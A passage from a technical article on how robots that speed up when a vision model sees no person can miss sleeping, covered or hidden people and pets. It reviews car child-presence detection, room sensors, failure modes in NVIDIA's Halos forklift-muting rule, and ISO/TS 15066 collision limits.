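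The detectors also missed people standing with their legs together 6.8 percentage points more often than people in mid-stride. Both effects remained when Khoshkdahan and colleagues looked only at people more than 110 pixels tall, so moving the camera closer would not remove either effect. Misses also depended on the score threshold. YOLOv12-X, a general detector, missed 5.5% of people when it kept every box and 51.3% when it kept only boxes with a score of at least 0.75.

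These street studies probably overstate how often a robot would wrongly speed up. They count a person as found only if the detector's box overlaps the labelled box by at least half. A box around the visible head and shoulders of someone behind a car can fail that test, but it would still slow a robot down.

An unusual posture alone seems to be a smaller obstacle than a cover. *Simultaneously-Collected Multimodal Lying Pose Dataset* (2020) tested several models on colour pictures of uncovered people in bed. Most models placed the joints roughly correctly, though many arranged the legs as if the person were standing. Some failed completely, for example when the person rested their head on their arms.

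A colour picture shows much less of a person who is under a blanket. For this reason, *In-Bed Human Pose Estimation from Unseen and Privacy-Preserving Image Domains* (2021) used colour pictures only of uncovered people. *Video object detection for privacy-preserving patient monitoring in intensive care* (2023) includes a frame in which a blue blanket hides both the patient and the bed, and another in which the software confused the blanket with a nurse's or doctor's blue jacket. *Multimodal In-bed Pose and Shape Estimation under the Blankets* (Yin, Robinson and Fu, 2020) still found estimating a covered person's pose and shape very challenging, even with depth, infrared and pressure measurements as well as colour.

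However, most of this research is about locating the arms and legs. A robot only needs to detect that somebody is in the bed, and a lump under the covers could be enough if the controller treats every unexplained lump as a person. The robot would then also move slowly around every unmade bed.

*Fast and Robust Detection of Fallen People from a Mobile Robot* (2017) describes a robot that uses a depth camera, mounted 1.16 metres up, to look for people lying on the floor. The software removes the floor and anything above a maximum height from the camera's data. It divides what is left into small patches, classifies each as part of a person or not, and combines the results from several frames. To reduce false alarms, it also rejects any detection where the robot's map does not show free floor. It would presumably reject a person asleep on a sofa, because the map would show the sofa as an obstacle.

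Tests with actors can make such systems look much better than they are. In *OmniFall*, Schneider, Marinov and colleagues (2025) trained a video model on the largest collection of staged falls. It recognised 92% of the fallen people in held-out recordings from that collection but only 10% in videos of genuine accidents. One reason is that actors get up immediately, so the recordings contain little footage of people who stay on the floor. An installer who tests a robot's camera by asking a colleague to lie down for a moment may get a similarly misleading result.

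Schneider and colleagues also found that general multimodal models confuse "fallen" with "lying". This is harmless for a robot that slows down in both cases, though it would be a serious error in a system that calls an ambulance.

### Why stillness hides a person

In software that compares each picture with a constantly updated background, a person who stays still gradually becomes part of the background. How quickly this happens follows from the usual updating method, which *Image Segmentation in Video Sequences* (2013) explains. Each picture's influence fades exponentially:

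new background = (1 − a) × old background + a × current picture

The weight a is small. After n pictures, a motionless person makes up 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ of the background where they are lying. With a weight of 0.01 and ten pictures a second, that share reaches half after 7 seconds and 90% after 23. As it grows, the difference between picture and background shrinks, until the software reports an empty floor. *Decomposition into Low-rank plus Additive Matrices for Background/Foreground Separation* (2015) gives the technical name for this as a "sleeping foreground object".

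One remedy is to update the background only where the software has not detected anything moving. This works if the person walked in and then lay down, but not if the software missed them on the way in. A fixed background avoids the fading, but it fails if somebody was already asleep in the room when the system recorded it. The software then detects that person only when they get up, when they are already moving next to a fast robot. It also detects a "ghost", the patch of bed or floor they have just uncovered.

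A vision-language model doesn't need a background picture, but designers often save money by running it only when something moves. *Asking a Multimodal LLM Whether Someone Fell* (Junca and Junca, 2026) tests such a monitor in an occupied bedroom. A thermal camera and a microphone record continuously, and the software sends a short clip to Gemini 3.8 Flash when movement and sound coincide or when the movement is very large. No clip is sent when a person is sleeping quietly, so the lack of a clip is not evidence that the room is empty.

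The model flagged none of the 22 clips that began with someone already on the floor after a staged fall, because its instructions were to report a fall only if an upright person had collapsed. A controller that treated "no fall" as "nobody on the floor" would have been wrong in all 22.

Another sentence in the prompt told the model that a person who goes out of view has not fallen. Junca and Junca had written it for a low camera behind a bed. When they removed it, the model reported 83% of the laboratory falls instead of 69%, and all nine of the bedroom falls that the camera could see instead of four. A prompt written for one camera position can therefore make the model miss falls at another, so an installer needs to test the prompt again whenever the camera moves.

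Desks create a milder version of the same problem, because people sit at them for hours, half hidden. Qaisar, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Study on Surveillance Video-Based Indoor Occupancy Measurement for Occupant-Centric Control*, recorded an open-plan university laboratory on five days. They counted the people visible in 20,722 frames by hand and compared several ways of detecting them:

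| Method | Occupied frames judged empty | "Empty" judgments that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8 detector | 9.5% | 69% |
| YOLOv8 with a vision-language model (LLaVA) | 7.1% | 52% |
| YOLOv8 with a text-only model (DeepSeek) | 6.0% | 40% |

The figures in the last column are calculated from the published counts. They are high because somebody was visible in 86% of the frames, which left few chances for an "empty" judgment to be right, and because the detector often reported people who weren't there. If a robot in this laboratory had sped up at every "empty" judgment, somebody would have been in view at least 40% of the time it was moving fast.

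DeepSeek received the detector's counts and confidence for each frame, along with the counts for the frames before and after, but not the images. It corrected changes that seemed implausible. This can restore a person the detector misses in one frame, but not one it misses in every frame. Qaisar and colleagues also told the model to choose the lower count when in doubt. They were controlling heating and ventilation, where a wrong count wastes energy or makes people less comfortable. A model used to decide whether a robot can move faster needs the opposite instruction, to choose the higher count when in doubt.

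### Pets

A robot can endanger a pet even when the model's output is correct. If a cat is lying in front of the robot in an otherwise empty room, and the model only has to detect people, "no one is present" is the correct output. A test that counts missed people would not record an error.

Conventional detectors have the same gap, although many of them can recognise animals. The general YOLO models were trained on COCO, a large image dataset whose 80 categories include cats and dogs. Software that looks for people keeps only the boxes labelled "person", so the detector may find a dog without the robot's controller receiving that detection. AEGIS, the prototype that widens a robot arm's safety margin as its model's answer ages, uses its model to count the human hands in view. A paw reaching for the object on the table counts as zero hands, so the arm may pass close to it.

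Asking the model about "any person or animal" is an obvious and easy improvement, but it doesn't help when the picture contains little or no evidence of the animal, as with a black cat on a dark carpet or a dog under the bed. Pets also break the assumptions behind the separation distance. A running cat is several times faster than the 1.6 metres a second that engineers assume for a walking person, and it can enter through a cat flap that has no door switch.

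There are few measurements of how often pets near household robots are missed, so it is hard to judge how much asking the model a better question would help. A more robust approach is to have the controller slow the robot for anything on the floor that it cannot match to known furniture. But shoes and laundry would cause many false alarms, so some owners would switch the check off.

### How cars detect a sleeping child

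Detecting a sleeping baby forgotten in a parked car is much the same problem in a smaller space. Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates the safety of new cars, awards points to cars that detect the child and raise an alarm. Its *Safe Driving Occupant Monitoring Protocol* (2026) requires the car to sense the child directly, from heartbeat, breathing, movement or another sign of life.

Indirect systems for detecting a child left in a car typically record that somebody opened a rear door before the journey and later remind the driver to check the back seat. Euro NCAP now rewards only direct sensing, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *CPD Systems in Euro NCAP Vehicles*, and the share of tested cars that have it rose from 12% in 2024 to 31% in 2025. Door switches around a robot have the same limit as the indirect systems, because they don't react to a child already inside.

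The system has to cover children up to the age of six. For children who climb into an unlocked car by themselves, it must also cover the driver's seat and the footwells, where a child might hide. Euro NCAP's *Child Presence Detection Evaluation* (2025) lists the cases that manufacturers have to demonstrate, and the sleeping children are the hardest:

| Age | Breaths per minute | Seconds per breath | Sleeping cases |
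|---|---|---|---|
| Newborn | 30 | 2.0 | Rear-facing seat, under a blanket and behind a sunshade |
| One year | 22 | 2.7 | Rear-facing seat, under a blanket |
| Three years | 20 | 3.0 | Child seat, under a blanket; lying on the rear seat |
| Six years | 18 | 3.3 | Child seat; lying on the rear seat |

In these cases only breathing may move the child's body. The blanket covers the child from the shoulders to the feet, including the arms. A camera would have to detect a newborn's chest moving through the blanket and often through the shade as well. Manufacturers may use cameras but must show that the system works in a range of light, such as by day and at night.

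Radar suits the task better because its waves pass through cloth and reflect from the body. As the chest rises, the path to the sensor and back gets shorter, which shifts the phase of the returning wave:

phase shift = 4π × chest movement / wavelength

Radar inside cars commonly operates at 60 gigahertz, where the wavelength is 5 millimetres. A chest movement of 1 millimetre therefore shifts the phase by about 2.5 radians, or 144 degrees, which is easy to measure when nothing else is moving. The shift repeats with each breath, so software can tell it from a single jolt.

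Breathing sensors are also easier to test because, unlike camera-based models, they have a single worst case that engineers can work out. It is roughly the smallest child, asleep and covered, in the least favourable seat. If a system reacts to occupants of any age and the manufacturer shows that a newborn is the hardest to detect, Euro NCAP requires data only for the newborn.

Laboratories can use dummies to test whether sensors detect children. According to 4activeSystems' *All CPD Dummies Now Officially Euro NCAP Certified* (2026), the company's child dummies reproduce breathing and small movements in four states from deep sleep to fully awake, and their material has the radar properties of human tissue. They are the closest equivalent to the dark cylinder used to test laser scanners, and makers of household robots could use them too. Euro NCAP does not let car manufacturers develop a system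 with dummies alone, because real children breathe in more varied ways. Manufacturers that use machine learning must also disclose the number, ages and sizes of the people in their samples. A similar rule for robots would reveal detectors trained only on adults.

Passing the test is still weak evidence that a robot could rely on the system. The laboratory checks a handful of cases, so a pass shows that the system can detect a sleeping newborn but not how often it misses one. The protocol also allows up to 15 seconds after locking before the first warning. A mistake in that time harms nobody, but a robot could not safely move fast during it.

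The rules also cover pets. Some cars have a pet mode for owners who leave a dog inside, and manufacturers must explain how it affects child detection. The laboratory then checks that this mode doesn't inadvertently switch the detection off. A household robot needs the same check, because an owner who is tired of the robot slowing down for the cat may disable a sensor that also detects babies.

### Radar, thermal cameras and pressure mats in a room

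Detecting people by radar is harder in a room than in a parked car. Echo strength falls with the fourth power of distance, so a chest 4 metres away returns 256 times less power than one at 1 metre. Curtains and fans move, and the robot's own arm moves far more than a sleeper's chest. Large metal objects block the waves. Thin walls let some through, so the radar may detect somebody in the next room.

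The robot could stand still while the radar checks for breathing. An adult who takes 12 breaths a minute needs 15 seconds to take three, and people with sleep apnoea can stop breathing for ten seconds or more, so a cautious designer would allow about half a minute. This delay is acceptable because sleeping people stay where they are, and door sensors can detect anyone who comes in meanwhile. Radar also picks up the breathing of cats and dogs, which causes false alarms in a car but is useful here because the robot needs to detect pets too.

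Thermal cameras measure the heat that surfaces give off, so they work in the dark. They can also show some of what a blanket hides, because a body warms the cloth above it. The 2021 in-bed study used this effect to train a model to turn a thermal picture of a covered person into a colour picture of that person uncovered. But a blanket that somebody has just pulled up is still cool, and a mattress stays warm after the sleeper has left. On a hot day, the contrast between a person and a sunlit floor can almost disappear.

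Cheap thermal sensors also have very few pixels. Junca and Junca used laboratory recordings from a sensor with 32 by 24 pixels and a 55-degree view. Five metres away, each pixel covers about 16 centimetres, so a 46-centimetre newborn is about three pixels long. The cheapest sensors have only 8 by 6 pixels, and at that resolution the newborn would be smaller than one pixel. When Junca and Junca reduced the recordings to 8 by 6 pixels, Gemini 3.8 Flash reported 34% of falls, down from 69%.

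The bedroom camera had 160 by 120 pixels, each covering about 3.4 centimetres at a distance of 5 metres, which is enough detail to show a baby. But about 28 times an hour, it closed its shutter for 1.8 seconds to recalibrate. A person can walk 2.9 metres in that time, so a robot's controller would have to treat each pause as a missing report.

Higher image resolution doesn't help if the model relies on a part of the body that is hidden. In *A computer vision-based model for occupancy detection using low-resolution thermal images* (2025), a model classified 12 occupied images as empty, out of a test set of 968, probably because the person's face was hardly visible when they had turned their head or were drinking. Someone asleep facing the wall could hide their face in a similar way all night, so the model could miss them too.

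A pressure mat under a mattress or carpet can detect a person without light, movement or a view of the body. *In-Bed Pose Estimation* (Yazıcı, Colantonio and Ekenel, 2024) lists pressure maps alongside thermal and depth images among the measurements that researchers use for covered sleepers. But a mat in the bed cannot detect a child who has fallen asleep on the sofa, and covering a whole flat would be expensive. The weight threshold is also a problem because Euro NCAP's newborn weighs 4 kilograms, about as much as a cat. An owner who raises the threshold until the cat no longer slows the robot also removes the protection for a baby.

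These sensors are useful together because a blanket that hides a person from the camera doesn't hide them from the radar or the mat. But if the controller slows the robot whenever any sensor reports a person, the false alarms from suitcases, fans and patches of sunlight add up. The robot might then be slow most of the time in a bedroom, and never allowing full speed there would have nearly the same effect without the expense of the sensors.

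## Systems that already speed up when a model sees no one

Driverless forklifts are slow at loading lorry trailers. There is little room inside, and the forklift's own safety sensors often register the walls and cargo as obstacles, so it crawls or stops. NVIDIA has designed software, the Halos Outside-In Safety Blueprint, that mutes the forklift's safety function in the trailer while cameras detect nobody nearby. "Outside-in" refers to the cameras being fixed to the building rather than the robot. NVIDIA has published the decision rule and most of the default settings, so readers can work out what the forklift does when the cameras miss someone.

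### From the cameras to the forklift

NVIDIA's sample installation has three cameras at a loading dock. According to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*, the detector is based on RT-DETR, a neural network that draws boxes around people and forklifts. A tracker follows each box from frame to frame. While calibrating the cameras, an installer draws a line across the trailer's entrance and marks a restricted area around it. The software reports when a person or a forklift crosses the line, and when a person is in the restricted area.

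Another program compares the reports from different cameras and merges those that describe the same event. It sends the result to the decision program, which signals the forklift to mute or unmute its safety function. The decision program can run on a separate part of the chip, with its own power supply and clock, so that it can keep working if the main processor fails. This separation makes the decision program more dependable but does not make the camera reports more dependable.

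The standard settings in NVIDIA's *Getting Started* turn off the vision-language model, so the judgment that no one is present comes from a conventional detector and a few lines of code. But NVIDIA's *Deployment Guide* allows any perception software that sends its messages in the same format, so an integrator could replace the detector with a vision-language model without changing the rule.

### The muting rule

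NVIDIA's *Integration Guide* gives the rule as a single line of code. The program mutes the forklift's safety function if the forklift is in the trailer, the count of people in the trailer is zero and nobody is in the restricted area. Otherwise it unmutes the function. It updates these three values from six kinds of report:

| Report from the cameras | Change in the decision program |
|---|---|
| Forklift crosses the line into the trailer | Forklift is inside |
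| Forklift crosses the line out of the trailer | Forklift is outside |
| Person crosses the line into the trailer | Count goes up by one |
| Person crosses the line out of the trailer | Count goes down by one |
| Person is in the restricted area | Area is occupied |
| Person is no longer in the restricted area | Area is clear |

The software checks the restricted area in frame after frame, so if the detector misses a worker in one frame and finds them in the next, the error lasts a fraction of a second. But a crossing happens only once, and if the cameras miss it, no later frame corrects the count.

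The direction of the line matters too. NVIDIA labels a crossing into the trailer "OUT", presumably because the forklift is leaving the warehouse. If an installer drew the line backwards, the program would record the forklift as inside the trailer whenever it drove back into the hall. It would then mute the safety function in the hall if the count was zero and the area around the gate was clear. A short test drive would reveal the mistake, if someone did one.

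### Whether a camera watches the inside of the trailer

NVIDIA's descriptions differ on whether the cameras watch the inside of the trailer. *Robot Safety* says that they "monitor the trailer interior". In the *Integration Guide*, the number of people inside comes only from line crossings, and the restricted area is near the gate. None of the six reports means that a camera has detected a person inside the trailer. *Known Limitations* lists the same types of events as supported for decisions: people or vehicles in a marked zone, line crossings, and people in restricted zones. *Getting Started* says that the lines are used to count people and infer their presence in areas that are partly hidden or that no camera covers.

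So the published program infers that the trailer is empty by counting the people who enter and leave, without seeing inside. The count is right only if it started from the right number and the cameras have recorded every crossing. NVIDIA's statement that the decision program "always knows" whether people are in the loading area is true only under those conditions.

An integrator could point a camera into the trailer and mark the interior as a second restricted area. NVIDIA's *Safety Decision Maker (SDM)* allows this because it leaves the decision logic to the integrator. The camera would help detect a worker standing in the open, but pallets would still hide anyone behind them, and the view would get worse as the trailer filled up.

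### How the count goes wrong

Suppose a worker walks into the trailer to straighten a pallet, and a stack of boxes hides them from the cameras as they cross the line, so the count stays at zero. The cameras may well have detected the worker in the restricted area a moment earlier, but that report ends when the worker leaves the area, whether they went back to the hall or into the trailer. When the forklift drives in, all three conditions hold, so the program mutes the safety function while the worker is in front of the forklift. The forklift's own sensors might have detected the worker, but they can no longer stop the forklift.

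The error may also persist after the worker leaves. The cameras record the exit, and the program subtracts one from the count, which becomes −1 if nothing stops it at zero. The program leaves the safety function on at −1, because it mutes the function only when the count is zero. But when the next worker enters, the count rises to zero, and the program mutes the safety function with that worker inside, even though the cameras recorded this entry correctly.

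Two workers who enter side by side can cause a similar error. The program that merges reports gives each pair a similarity score:

similarity = 0.4 × timing + 0.4 × position + 0.2 × other attributes

Each part lies between 0 and 1, and the other attributes include the type of object and its speed. According to NVIDIA's *SEI Configuration*, which gives these weights, the program merges two reports if their similarity is at least 0.4. Two reports with the same time stamp therefore reach the threshold on timing alone, wherever the people are. If one camera detects only the left-hand worker and another only the right-hand one, the program may merge the two entries into one. The count would then return to zero when the first worker comes out, while the second is still inside. A low threshold suits recognising one event from several angles better than it suits counting.

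A worker who is already in the trailer when the program starts never crosses the line. If the count starts at zero, as a new counter usually does, the program treats the trailer as empty. This could easily happen after a power cut or a software update during a shift.

A fault has the same effect. After certain faults, the program keeps the forklift's safety function on until somebody releases it, then resets its own internal state. If the reset sets the count to zero, it erases a correct record that a worker is inside. The forklift doesn't speed up immediately, because the program also sends an unmute command on release. The danger comes the next time the forklift drives in, when the program mutes the safety function based on the new count.

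| What happened | Count | People inside | When the forklift drives in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras missed one worker's entry | 0 | 1 | Muted |
| Missed worker left (count −1), another entered | 0 | 1 | Muted |
| Two entered, one entry recorded, one left | 0 | 1 | Muted |
| Worker was inside when the program started at zero | 0 | 1 | Muted |
| Worker was inside when a release reset the count | 0 | 1 | Muted |
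| Cameras missed one worker's exit | 1 | 0 | Not muted |

In the last case nobody is in danger, but the forklift moves slowly through an empty trailer for no visible reason. Staff will notice and complain, and the obvious fix is to restart the program. A restart also erases any correct count, so this fix leads them to create the error they won't notice.

Even a very good camera system would sometimes miscount. If workers entered a trailer 50 times a day and the cameras recorded 99.9% of the entries, they would miss one about every 20 days.

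### Late and missing messages

By default, Halos treats a report as stale once it is more than a second old. NVIDIA explains that the software discards stale reports so that decisions rest on recent events. This works well for the restricted area, because a newer report soon replaces the old one, but it means the count can miss people. If the network delays the report of a worker entering the trailer by 1.2 seconds, Halos discards the report and doesn't count the worker, who is still inside.

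The *Deployment Guide* lists several ways that reports can also be lost without a delay. The program that reads the cameras' messages silently drops any it cannot parse. If it fails to receive a message, it logs the error and continues. The merging program rejects reports whose camera name doesn't match the configuration. NVIDIA acknowledges that a problem in the message system shows up as "an absence of events rather than an error". If this happens while the forklift is in the trailer with its safety function muted, the function stays muted.

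The last stretch, from the merging program's gateway to the decision program, is better protected because its messages carry sequence numbers. The system treats a gap in the numbers as a fault and enters its safe state. But this check can't detect a crossing that was lost before the last stretch, because that leaves no gap.

The programs also exchange short signals, called heartbeats, to detect failures. With the shipped settings, if the program that reads the cameras' messages stops working, the merging program can take about 250 seconds to mark it as failed, unless another check finds the fault first. On the forklift's side, NVIDIA's sample receiver allows ten missed heartbeats by default. It counts the first after 5 seconds and each further one after another 5.5, so a broken connection goes unreported for almost 55 seconds. The launch commands printed in the guide raise the limit to 100,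 or about nine minutes. NVIDIA recommends that value only for demonstrations over a poor network, but people copy commands from guides. A real forklift would have its own receiver, which should unmute the safety function by itself within a fraction of a second of losing contact.

### The image-quality monitor

A separate program, the Safety AI Monitor, checks whether the pictures are good enough to rely on. During installation it records each camera's normal brightness, contrast, sharpness, level of detail and colour, for 300 seconds in NVIDIA's examples, and it then compares every later frame with that record. NVIDIA's *Safety AI Monitor (SAIM)* lists the problems the monitor can detect, including a blocked or fogged lens, poor focus, faulty exposure, a lost connection and damaged video. At start-up the monitor treats every camera as unreliable until it has received a series of healthy frames.

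This monitor is a sensible safeguard against one of the objections to cameras, that a detector can mistake a dirty lens for an empty room. But it checks the picture, not the detector's output. If a worker crouches behind a pallet in good light, the picture is still sharp, bright and otherwise normal, so the monitor passes it. NVIDIA describes the monitor as finding "out-of-distribution" images, which usually means images unlike a model's training data but here means images unlike that camera's usual ones. A worker in a posture absent from the detector's training data would hardly change the frame's average brightness or sharpness.

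The monitor can also contribute to a wrong count. When it flags a camera as untrustworthy, the decision program discards that camera's reports. If steam fogs the lens for a minute and a worker enters the trailer during that time, the entry isn't counted. Once the steam clears, the monitor reports the camera as healthy again, but the count is still zero. Entries also go uncounted for the first minute or so after start-up, while the system checks that the cameras work. It isn't required to make a similar check that the trailer is empty.

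NVIDIA's accounts differ about what happens in the meantime. According to its announcement, when a camera degrades, the decision program turns the forklift's safety function back on until conditions improve. The *Deployment Guide* lists the failure of all safety-relevant cameras among the faults that trigger the safe state, but not a fault in just one. The difference matters at a dock where only one of three cameras has a clear view of the entrance. In the version that merges several cameras into one three-dimensional view, the reports don't record which camera they came from, so the program doesn't discount any of them when a camera is bad.

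Version 1.3 adds another monitor, which checks whether the detection software is working. NVIDIA labels it a preview. When the monitor finds a fault, the decision program logs new reports without acting on them, but the fault doesn't trigger a safe state. If a worker then walks up to a forklift whose safety function is already muted, a report of that worker would not unmute the function.

### The latched safe state

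Version 1.3 also introduced a "latched" safe state, meaning that the system stays in it even after the fault has gone. The decision program then repeats the unmute command together with an error signal. Five faults cause this:

- loss of the gateway's heartbeats
- a fault in the merging program
- a timeout because decision messages are no longer fresh
- a gap or other error in the message sequence
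- failure of all cameras that matter for safety.

To release the latch, an operator types "release" at the receiver. The decision program rejects the command if any of the faults is still active. Otherwise it sends one more unmute command and resets its state.

This works like the reset button outside a robot cell. The *Deployment Guide* tells the operator to confirm first that the forklift is outside the trailer and the marked area and that no one is in either place, because the decision program "cannot see the work area". Restarting the count at zero is correct if the operator actually walks over and looks. The safety of the next loading run then depends on the operator's judgment that no one is present, which the cameras only keep up to date.

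However, the system can release the latch without anybody looking. A script can send the release command, and the receiver sends one automatically shortly after it restarts. The decision program accepts the command if the original fault has cleared. NVIDIA's *Deploy the Safety Core* states that an operator must release the latch. That is how it should work, but the receiver's automatic request makes the statement untrue after a restart. An integrator who adopts the design should remove the automatic request.

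The latch responds to five faults, all of them failures of programs, connections or cameras. It does not respond if these all work but the system fails to count a worker.

### What TÜV Rheinland inspected

NVIDIA describes the trailer-loading example as "a safety concept inspected by TÜV Rheinland", a German testing company. A safety concept is a plan that normally sets out the hazards, the functions meant to control them and how reliable those functions must be. An inspector can find such a plan sound without measuring how often the cameras at a particular dock miss a worker.

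*Robot Safety* describes trailer loading in much the same words, but it also advertises "solutions developed, tested, and inspected by TÜV Rheinland", which sounds more like the approval of a finished product. Neither description names the standard, the performance level, the software version or the date. NVIDIA also mentions assessments by TÜV Rheinland and TÜV SÜD of its development processes and of other parts of the Halos range, but these are not assessments of the muting rule.

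Anyone who sells a forklift with this function must still have the whole system assessed. NVIDIA's inspection laboratory can check how a manufacturer has integrated the Halos components, and the manufacturer then takes the result to an outside certifier. As a muting function, the system would have to be as reliable as the scanner it mutes. NVIDIA's *Robotics Safety* promotes Halos as a "production-ready software stack", but the release notes for version 1.3 describe the blueprint as early access and warn that some features are in alpha and should not be used in production.

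The design also assumes a single forklift. If a second one enters the area, the software may not be able to determine which one a command is for. If one forklift is in an empty trailer, the software could then mute the safety function of the other while it is driving among people in the hall.

### Robots that slow for the people they detect

Halos includes a second example, also a preview, in which four cameras in a simulated warehouse monitor the distance between a person and Digit, a humanoid robot made by Agility. Digit moves normally if the person is more than 2 metres away, slows down between 1 and 2 metres, and stops below 1 metre. These thresholds leave little margin. Given the brakes, reaction time and allowances in the earlier worked example, a robot could stop within 1 metre only if it was moving at about 0.65 metres a second or slower. The software also accepts reports up to a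 second old, so a person it places 2 metres away may already have walked to within 40 centimetres of the robot.

The example handles missing commands more carefully than most. The robot's receiver collects commands for a tenth of a second and follows the most cautious one. If no command arrives, it keeps following the last one, so a robot that has slowed for a person stays slow. But a robot that was moving at normal speed continues to do so until it reaches a missed-heartbeat limit.

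The sample code printed in the *Integration Guide* resets the command for each report in a batch, so the last report determines the final command. If one person is half a metre from the robot, another is 5 metres away, and the report about the distant person comes last, the code replaces "stop" with "normal". The guide warns against this outcome in the paragraph above the code. NVIDIA's full program may handle it correctly, but integrators often start from the printed version.

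A virtual fence is simpler. The robot stops when a detector finds a person in a zone drawn in the camera picture. Such a fence might use YOLOv8n, the smallest of the YOLOv8 detectors, accept boxes with a score of at least 0.65, and let the robot resume after three seconds without a detection. At 30 frames a second, the detector would have to miss a person in 90 frames in a row before the robot moved again. This protects well against flickering detections, but does little for a person who sits down behind a machine and looks the same in all 90 frames. The threshold is also high for this purpose. It prevents needless stops, but as Khoshkdahan and colleagues' street pictures showed, a high threshold can make a detector miss far more people.

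The buffer delays the return to full speed, but it doesn't make the detector faster at finding somebody who has just walked in.

The neural network on Kim and colleagues' electric-motor production line has an easier task than a person detector, because it only has to detect external objects, whether they are crouching workers or trolleys. It does have to distinguish them from the robot's own arms and the motors they carry, so a hand right beside a gripper is probably the hardest case. Because the network's laser-based sensor measures distances, a designer could also add a simple check, independent of the network, that stops the robot if there is a solid surface where there should be empty space.

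SafeHumanoid uses a vision-language model to describe images from the robot's own camera. The system finds the stored situation that best matches the description and uses the arm speed and stiffness listed for it. Stiffness is how strongly the arms resist being pushed aside. The arms move slowly and give way easily near a person, but can be faster and stiffer when no person is present.

Adjusting both speed and stiffness is a good idea when the model is right, because a slow, soft arm does less harm if it touches someone. But a soft arm is most valuable when the model has missed someone, and in that case SafeHumanoid makes the arm stiff as well as fast, so one wrong answer removes both protections. Low stiffness would be a better backup if it were kept regardless of the model's output, or if a separate sensor controlled it. The delay of up to 1.4 seconds also affects both protections, because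 the arms presumably keep their old speed and stiffness until the new answer arrives.

AEGIS, the tabletop arm described earlier, at least lets its confidence in an old answer fade.

Digit 5, the current version of Agility's humanoid, stops or sits down when it detects a person. Sitting prevents the robot from toppling onto someone, as it could if its power were cut. Sitting also takes longer than braking, so the robot has to detect people from farther away. If sitting down took two seconds, a person could walk 3.2 metres in that time. When Digit detects no one, it keeps walking and lifting. Agility is building NVIDIA's safety computer and software into its detection system and is having the NVIDIA laboratory inspect the result. An outside company has yet to certify it.

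| System | When it detects no one | What can still protect a person it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Halos, trailer loading | Mutes the forklift's safety function | Nothing that depends on the muted function |
| Halos, distance to Digit | Normal speed, or the last command | Digit's own safety functions, which stay on |
| Virtual fence in the example | Resumes after three seconds | Separate safeguards, such as a force limit |
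| Kim and colleagues' production line | Normal speed | Separate safeguards, such as a force limit |
| SafeHumanoid | Arms can be faster and stiffer | Little, because the arms no longer give way easily |
| Digit 5 | Continues working | Safeguards that don't rely on the same detector |

### Whether the cameras add protection or remove it

NVIDIA's main argument for cameras outside the robot is that the robot's own sensors have a limited view. A wall, a load on the forks or a parked vehicle can hide a worker from a forklift until the two are very close. A camera under the roof may have a clear view of both, so it can slow the forklift sooner than the forklift's own scanner could. The argument is convincing, and it holds even for a mediocre detector, as long as the cameras can slow the forklift but not speed it up.

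The argument is weaker when the cameras mute the scanner. Suppose the cameras miss 1 person in 100, the scanner misses 1 in 1,000, and the two fail independently. If either can stop the forklift, it fails to stop only when both miss the person, which happens once in 100,000 encounters. If the cameras can mute the scanner, the forklift fails to stop whenever the cameras miss the person, which happens once in 100 encounters however good the scanner is. The trailer-loading design mutes the scanner inside the trailer, the part of the dock that the cameras cover least.

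NVIDIA also argues that the robot makes fewer needless stops, which is very plausible if the scanner reacts to trailer walls. But NVIDIA claims "higher throughput and more reliable safety coverage" without giving figures for loading times, needless stops or missed people, so nobody outside the company can weigh the time saved against the added risk. Muting the scanner adds a danger if warehouses now run the forklift very slowly, but a camera system that keeps count could well be an improvement if a worker with an override key now switches off the scanner after a quick glance into the trailer.

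A warehouse could avoid some needless stops without muting the forklift's safety function. Many safety scanners can store several protective fields and switch between them. Inside the trailer, the controller could select a field narrow enough to exclude the walls and short enough to let the forks reach the cargo, and keep the forklift's speed low enough to stop within that field. The forklift would move more slowly than with the safety function muted, but it would still stop for a worker directly in its path.

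Modest changes could also make the muting rule much safer. A trailer usually has one entrance, so it suits the method of checking a room once and then watching the door. Halos watches the door but leaves out the check. The program could treat the count as unknown after every start, reset, camera fault or lost message, and keep the safety function on until somebody has looked inside. It could also treat an exit that would take the count below zero as proof that it missed an entry, and latch the safe state.

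A vision-language model might be useful for checking inside the trailer before each run. As at a reset button, it would have only a veto, blocking the muting if it found a person or a pile large enough to hide one.

NVIDIA already has a tool that could test such changes. Its Regression Testing Reporter, a preview feature in version 1.3, runs the real detection and decision software on simulated camera pictures and compares the forklift's commands with where the simulated people actually are. It scores whether each alarm started and ended at the right time. Simulated workers are probably easier to detect than real ones in dusty clothes, so the measured miss rate would be lower than the real one. But errors in the count don't depend on how realistic the pictures are, and a test that starts with a worker already in the trailer would expose one of them on the first run.

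## What happens when the robot hits someone it missed

A robot that hits someone it failed to detect does so at a speed its designer chose for an empty room. The energy of the collision grows with the square of the speed, so an arm moving at 1.5 metres a second delivers 36 times as much energy as one at 0.25. The harm depends on which part of the body the arm hits, and especially on whether that part can move out of the way.

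### The contact model

ISO/TS 15066 treats a collision as two masses with a spring between them. One mass represents the robot, the other the part of the body that moves when the robot hits it, and the spring represents the soft tissue. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, derive the limits from this model step by step. The spring compresses until both masses move at the same speed. At that moment the force reaches its peak, and the energy in the spring is

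E = ½ × μ × v² = F² / 2k

Here v is the speed of the impact, F the peak force and k the stiffness of the body part. The combined mass μ follows from the robot's effective mass and the body part's:

μ = (robot mass × body mass) / (robot mass + body mass)

Solving for the speed gives the limit:

highest speed = permitted force / √(μ × k)

Doubling the permitted force doubles the permitted speed. The robot's effective mass is half the mass of its moving parts plus the full mass of whatever it carries. The masses that the specification assigns to body parts are partly conventions. For the thigh, it uses 75 kilograms, the mass of a whole adult, because a standing person can't pull the leg back.

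For contact shorter than half a second, the permitted force is twice the clamping limit, except on the skull, forehead and face, where it equals the clamping limit. Zanella and colleagues object that the formula treats even a clamped body part as free to move. They instead give a clamped part infinite mass, which makes μ equal to the robot's whole effective mass. They say Annex M of ISO 10218-2:2025 adopted the specification's method unchanged, so their objection applies to the new standard too.

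### An adult's hand and back at two speeds

In *ISO/TS 15066*, Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022) applied the formula to several robots, including the UR10e, an arm with an effective mass of 10.87 kilograms. An adult's hand counts as 0.6 kilograms, with a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre and a limit of 280 newtons for brief contact. The combined mass is 0.57 kilograms, which gives a top speed of about 1.4 metres a second. If the hand is resting against a table, the combined mass is 10.87 kilograms and the top speed falls to 0.31 metres a second.

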